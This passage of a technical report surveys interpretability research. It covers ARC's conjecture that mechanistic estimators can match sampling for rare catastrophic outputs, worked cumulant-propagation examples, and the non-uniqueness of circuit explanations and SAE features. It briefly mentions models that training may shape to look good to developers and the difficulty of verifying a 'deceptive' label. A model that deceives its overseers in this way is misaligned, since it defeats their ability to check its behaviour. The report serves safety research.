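Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose we can see from a program's code that it labels a model's output catastrophic only when three conditions are all true. If each condition holds once in a million inputs and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

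A million samples contain only about one example of each condition, so the result is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to rule this out, but a mechanistic estimate can leave out the connection until a person or an algorithm adds it to the explanation.

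Hilton points out that a rare event can become much more likely when a model's inputs change after training, so even a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ may be worth worrying about. ARC hopes to train models to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurs in the training data.

### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* turns this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture and θ the weights of one network, which takes a context c and an input x and returns a number M_θ(c, x). The goal is to estimate the average output over random inputs x for a given context. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

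1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E is an average and Var is a variance. The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

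Without the context c, there would be only one average to estimate, so the explanation could contain that average and the estimator could copy it without using any of the network's structure. A random context of 100 bits gives about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network. The error bound applies on average over contexts because some contexts could be impossible to estimate well. For example, if c were a program for the network to run, no explanation written in advance could cover every possible program.

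ARC defends the principle by arguing that knowing the structure should never leave you worse off than checking inputs blindly. Take a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If we know from the explanation that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest return 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

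The last case is why the principle requires estimators only to match sampling. Some of a network's behaviour may have no pattern, and then the only way to learn what the network does is to run it. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure, but the principle doesn't imply this.

### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful in practice only if it can be found, so a second version of the principle adds an explaining algorithm E that runs alongside the training algorithm T. Both receive the same random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. T produces the weights and E produces the explanation, and E's running time is at most a constant multiple of T's. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a model would take twice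 as much computation as training alone. ARC considers this extra computation small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

Watching the training may be necessary as well as convenient. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs. Finished weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way, but an algorithm that tracked training could record each piece of structure as it was added, before it became hidden.

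The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation, so a wrong explanation could produce a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it can only weaken the bound. *Competing with sampling* defends this by arguing that the accuracy guarantee would cover T and E together, and that some facts have no short proof. For example, if training tried many random settings and kept an unusually unlucky one, E could state this but not prove it. A checkable version would multiply the time limit by the number of weights, which would be impractical for a model with billions of them.

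### Explanations that people cannot read

ARC expects that the explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. For a model with a trillion weights, it might consist of a trillion numbers in a formal language that only the estimator uses. An explanation usually has to be shorter than the network or easier to use, and this one would be easier to use only for an algorithm.

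A developer would get accurate predictions, such as the probability that a model leaks a password, but no readable explanation of why it might leak one. The estimator would meet Sharkey and colleagues' test of understanding, which is to predict behaviour from mechanisms, without any person understanding the network.

This is a loss if the aim is for people to follow a model's reasoning. But it also removes the need to assume that a capable network can be divided into parts that make sense to a person. Sparse circuits and named concepts both rely on that assumption, but ARC thinks that in general such a division isn't possible, at least not completely.

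### Cumulant propagation, with a small layer worked

The most developed estimator is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron without running it on any input. The method describes the distribution of each layer's activations with summary numbers called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes them.

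The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so they measure departures from it. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to compute exactly. The activation function's effect is harder to compute, so the method replaces the function with a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution (a Hermite expansion) and drops the terms that matter least.

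To illustrate the steps, suppose a small network has two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), and its output is ReLU(a₁ − a₂).

1. Before the first ReLU, both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6.
2. After the ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The expansion gives their covariance as 0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) + …, which is 0.150 + 0.029 + …, or about 0.180.
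3. The difference a₁ − a₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
4. If this difference were normally distributed, the mean output would be 0.399 × √0.322 ≈ 0.226.

The true mean is about 0.178. The estimate is too high because a₁ − a₂ isn't close to normal (it is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off). Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.206. Keeping more cumulants therefore helps, but it takes more computation.

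Wide random networks are much easier. Each neuron adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated terms, so its input is close to normally distributed. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of the order of 1/√n, so its powers in the expansion above shrink quickly. But a neuron's variance, its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink with width. Using two terms of the expansion for the variance in step 2 would give 0.330 instead of 0.341, however wide the network. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such repeated terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

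### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of n, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The theorem bounds the average error over random weights. A single network could have a larger error, though at most one in a hundred can have a squared error more than 100 times the average.

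The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256 and compared the methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theory predicts they would beat sampling again in wider networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that, despite the savings in arithmetic, the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer because nobody has optimised the code.

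The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test for whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With a computing budget of about 5,695 sampled runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error below 30% for probabilities about 100 times lower than that (roughly 1 in 570,000). It still beat all the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

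These estimates can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC has tried the same approach on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at counting the solutions of random logical formulas and at estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap. The methods are less successful on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is found by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, then summing the products over every possible choice.

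The behaviour of deep networks is still hard to estimate, even when the weights are random. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation algorithms for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that current methods break down as depth grows and calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

### Why trained networks are harder

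Training can make specific high-order relationships between neurons important. Suppose three neurons output random bits, with the third equal to 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances match those of three independent bits. An estimator that tracked only those would put the probability that all three are 0 at 1/8, but the true figure is 1/4, because the third is 0 whenever the first two are both 0. A third-order cumulant would reveal the link, but 1,000 neurons have about 166 million sets of three, so the estimator needs an explanation that identifies which sets matter.

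ARC compares its task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training. One idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, so that the methods for random networks apply again. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says this probably won't work exactly as proposed. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights, in which case the structure that matters would be in the scrambled result.

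The case closest to being solved is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Here the explanation stores coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and in late 2025 ARC believed it could collect them during training. The average output depends on an infinite sum built from these coefficients. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for smaller hidden layers.

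Earlier experiments on trained language models were more practical and less ambitious. Hilton describes estimating the probability that a transformer would choose a particular unlikely token as its top prediction. The transformers had one to four layers and about a million parameters, the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 model runs. The best method that used the models' internals split each sampled activation vector before the output layer into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, so that 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. The internal method used only the last layer and relied on sampled runs, so it was far from the deduction that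 ARC now wants.

### Objections and ARC's replies

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture, and Wu and colleagues call their version of it "bold". If true, it would let you estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The successes so far all concern random problems with no learned structure to explain, so they support the method more than the general principle. ARC replies that random cases have to come first, and that each can be tested against sampling.

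The missing definition of "mechanistic" is a more awkward problem, because without one the principle cannot be proved or refuted in general. Dropping the third condition, that the algorithm be mechanistic, would make the principle trivial, since ordinary sampling already meets its time limit and, on average, its error bound. ARC responds that its researchers have firm enough opinions about which algorithms count as mechanistic to guide their work. That seems adequate for research on particular cases, where others can inspect the algorithm, but a developer could not yet cite the principle as a standard that a model had met.

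Real inputs are also a difficulty, because no analysis of a chatbot's weights can establish how often people will ask it for homework help. Researchers have to measure that from data. Winer argues that measuring inputs this way is acceptable because training may have optimised the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has optimised the world to do so. An estimator could learn the distribution of inputs from samples and still deduce what the model does with them, but ARC has spent very little time on how to do this.

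Winer also acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" involving learned structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead the organisation, says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He notes that the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of maths problem is currently to run it and count. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

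## Whether a proved explanation is unique and means what its labels say

Even when a verifier has proved that a circuit matches its network on every input in some region, a second circuit that works differently might pass the same check, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either one. The names researchers give to a circuit's parts are a separate problem, because they usually don't appear in the proof.

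### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR perfectly. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, such as "x₁ or x₂, but not both" and "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas that the network was deep enough to implement.

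They then searched in both directions that interpretability researchers use. Starting from circuits, they ran every part of the network by itself, kept the parts that always gave the right answer, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two of the formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when the neurons were edited. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and they found 159 ways to place them in the network.

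As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates.

Proofs would not have ruled out these competing explanations. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, XOR has only four cases, so a circuit that passes all four is provably correct.

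The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit creates another working circuit. Requiring minimal circuits would eliminate those duplicates but still leave more than one circuit. In the six-component XOR network that Hadad and colleagues used to compare kinds of minimality, v₁ alone is faithful, and so are four pairs (v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅). All five circuits are subset-minimal. One could pick the smallest, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

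Larger networks also have competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are still not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the different circuits it found were interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

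How much a circuit varies between examples and tasks also depends on the size of its components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are similar across examples of the same task, but they are also similar across unrelated tasks because they mostly share the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

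### What it means to implement an algorithm

Outputs can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer, so researchers also edit the intermediate steps and compare the results. Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction*, makes this comparison exact. It sorts the network's neurons into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group that the algorithm ignores. A map for each group translates its activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network N if

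τ(run of N after edit i) = run of the algorithm after edit ω(i)

for every permitted edit i. Here τ translates the activations and ω translates the edit. In other words, you get the same result whether you edit the network and then translate, or translate first and then edit the algorithm.

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows what edits can reveal. The input is four bits, and the answer is "yes" if the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) both match or both fail to match. Two algorithms always give the right answer:

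| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Does x₁ equal x₂? | Does x₁ equal x₂? |
| Step 2 | Does x₃ equal x₄? | Work out the answer from all four bits |
| Output | Do steps 1 and 2 agree? | Copy step 2 |

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both algorithms output "no". If we force step 1 to "no", the two steps agree in algorithm A, so its output becomes "yes". Algorithm B still outputs "no" because nothing in it uses step 1.

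A small ReLU network can do the same task. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair, which together give p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|. The later layers compute

ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

which is 0 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no". For 1, 1, 0, 1, p is 0 and q is 1, so the output is 0.01. If you replace the first pair's neurons with their activations from an input where x₁ and x₂ differ, p becomes 1 and the output becomes 0. The answer changes to "yes", as algorithm A predicts.

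Whether this favours A depends on what counts as editing a single step. If you instead translate step 2 of algorithm B as "p equals q", then changing step 1 without changing step 2 means flipping both p and q. That edit never changes the network's answer, as algorithm B predicts. So the network implements B under this translation and A under the earlier one. Both translations are exact for every activation the network produces on its 16 possible inputs.

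### If any mapping is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom has almost no limit. If the mapping between activations and variables can be any reversible function within each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered (1, 2, 3 and so on), as all finite texts can.
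- No layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The theorem holds because the mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Each layer's activations still identify the input, so the mapping can recover the input and calculate the value the algorithm would have at that step. After an edit, the mapping can set the activations so that the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. The edits permitted here swap in values from other inputs, as in ordinary patching.

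The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that two people found something and one of them gave it to someone, and must name the other person. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear mappings between Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for this task. The match was perfect even when the models' weights were random. A perfect score under an unrestricted mapping is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

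Restricting the mapping makes the result informative again. The strictest option is to assign whole neurons to each variable, and a looser one is to allow linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. Linear maps rule out the alternative translation above, because no weighted sum of p and q can have one value at (0,0) and (1,1) and a different value at (1,0) and (0,1). When Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter model through training, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's task performance, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start.

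Another restriction is that the mapping must work on new kinds of input. The non-linear mappings failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This restriction seems sensible, since a mapping that has memorised particular names describes those names more than it describes the model.

Each of these restrictions has a drawback. There is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search would miss them. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing but admit they can't justify this formally. A guarantee could at least state the class of mappings it allows, along with the error and the set of inputs. That still wouldn't make the explanation unique, because the XOR network had 159 placements even with mappings limited to groups of whole neurons.

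### When two explanations count as the same

Many rival circuits may be variants of one explanation. Sun and Toneva, whose measure of interpretive compression appeared at the start of this report, treat two explanations as equivalent if the same circuits implement both. More generally, they measure the distance between two explanations by taking each circuit that implements either one, finding its distance to the nearest circuit that implements the other, and using the largest of these distances. Here too, the permitted mappings must be restricted, because otherwise every circuit would implement every explanation and all explanations would be equivalent.

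Sun and Toneva also give a test that doesn't require knowing what either explanation is. To compare models 1 and 2, it makes a variant of model 1 by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether model 1's activations are more similar to the variant's or to model 2's, and repeats this with the models' roles reversed. If the models share an explanation, each result should be about equally likely, which gives a score of 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. (Tensor similarity, by contrast, compares only the functions that networks compute.)

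They tried the test on six hand-written transformer programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. With 100 variants of each program, different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average against each other but only 0.01 against the programs that look for duplicates. On the task of naming the other person, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had found, by studying the circuits, that the two families solve this task differently.

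The theorem behind the test gives a lower bound:

distance between explanations ≥ (difference in activations − allowances) / (L + 1)

The difference in activations measures how badly a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's. The allowances cover differences in the models' outputs and imperfections in the linear description, and L is the largest factor by which a change to the circuit can be magnified in the activations. A large enough difference in activations therefore proves that the explanations differ. Proving that they are the same is harder, because the upper bound on the distance includes the interpretive compression of both explanations. This term is large for a very abstract explanation, so similar activations do little to prove that the explanations match.

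### Good labels for random networks

Even a unique explanation would need correct labels. Researchers usually have a language model write them, then score each label by how well it predicts where its feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each word's vector, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

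One possible reason is that text is made of many rare features. Suppose a word's vector is Dz, where z is a list with few nonzero entries and D holds a direction for each entry. Multiplying by random weights W gives (WD)z, which has different directions but the same sparse list. An SAE could recover z from the random network without finding anything the network had learned.

The scores didn't capture one difference between the features. In random models, the features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while in the later layers of trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing useful from trained models. They recommend comparing every result with a random model, which seems reasonable and takes little effort.

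### Features that depend on the random seed

The random weights an SAE starts from affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its weights closely matched those of a feature in the other SAE. Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

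Not all the unshared features were noise. The label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" predicted one feature's activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. SAEs with an older activation function and sparsity penalty agreed more often, so the instability also depends partly on the method.

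Later work suggests that the stable features matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They matched features by output direction alone, which is a looser standard. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

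The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run. Different SAEs may learn different axes for the same plane. If so, the plane is reproducible, but the individual axes and their labels are not.

### What a proof about feature 4,021 leaves out

Suppose Ladner and Althoff's method proves that an SAE reproduces a layer to within δ, and that feature 4,021 has the label "Polish surnames". In the proof, the feature is a number, z₄₀₂₁, multiplied by a direction. If you change the label to "types of cheese", the proof is still valid, because the label isn't part of the statement being proved.

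Two SAEs trained from different seeds could both pass the same test. If each reconstructs the layer's activations to within δ for every input in the box, their reconstructions differ by at most 2δ. The SAEs could still share only a third of their features and have quite different labels.

To prove that a label is right, you first have to replace it with an exact rule. "The current token is a double quotation mark" is easy to write as a rule, and a verifier could in principle check that a feature is active exactly when the rule holds. Nobody has a comparable rule for "the model is being deceptive". A label can also be true but incomplete, as when a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after. No labelling can help if the replacement network lacks the feature an auditor needs.

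### How much the ambiguity matters

Several explanations of a circuit can be true at once if they describe it at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical process that carries it out. For example, "it closes the string with the right quotation mark" and "it copies a sign from the opening mark" describe the same circuit at different levels. This distinction doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. They note that physics also has rival formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions, so it may be unreasonable to expect a unique explanation.

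If two explanations provably match a network on the same inputs, both predict its behaviour on those inputs, which is enough for many purposes. The choice between them matters when someone relies on an explanation for inputs outside the proved set, or uses it to decide which part of the network to edit.

Researchers can test a feature's label by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active in new kinds of text, and whether raising or lowering the feature changes the output as the label suggests. The bracket-counting circuit passed a test of this kind when it correctly predicted that the full model would fail on long lists. Such tests can expose a wrong label, but they rely on samples, so they don't guarantee that a label is right.

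### A theorem that does identify concepts

Some theorems do guarantee a unique set of concepts, if the data meet certain conditions. Pierre Comon proved a classic one in 1994, for a method called independent component analysis. Suppose the activations are

h = A·c,

where c is a list of concept values and A is a fixed matrix that can be inverted. If the concepts are statistically independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, then the activations determine the concepts. Any other independent list that fits the data contains the same concepts, possibly in a different order or on a different scale.

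The normal distribution is an exception because two independent, normally distributed concepts of equal variance form a round cloud when plotted against each other. Their coordinates stay independent under any rotation of the axes, so the data can't identify the original pair. By contrast, two independent concepts that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability form the corners of a square. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the new coordinates (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. When the first is √2, both concepts are +1, so the second must be 0. The new coordinates therefore aren't independent, which rules them out as the original concepts.

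Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Concepts in text are rarely independent; for example, "hospital" and "nurse" tend to occur together. The matrix A can't be inverted if there are more concepts than activations, as in superposition. The theorem also doesn't name the concepts or show that the model uses them.

Uniqueness also depends on the equation being linear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if any smooth reversible function can mix the concepts, infinitely many different lists of statistically independent concepts fit the same data. This closely resembles the result about unrestricted mappings between networks and algorithms. Later theorems restore uniqueness by assuming more about the data, for example that the concepts' distributions change in known ways over time. Méloux and colleagues warn that constraints strong enough to single out one explanation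 may not be realistic.
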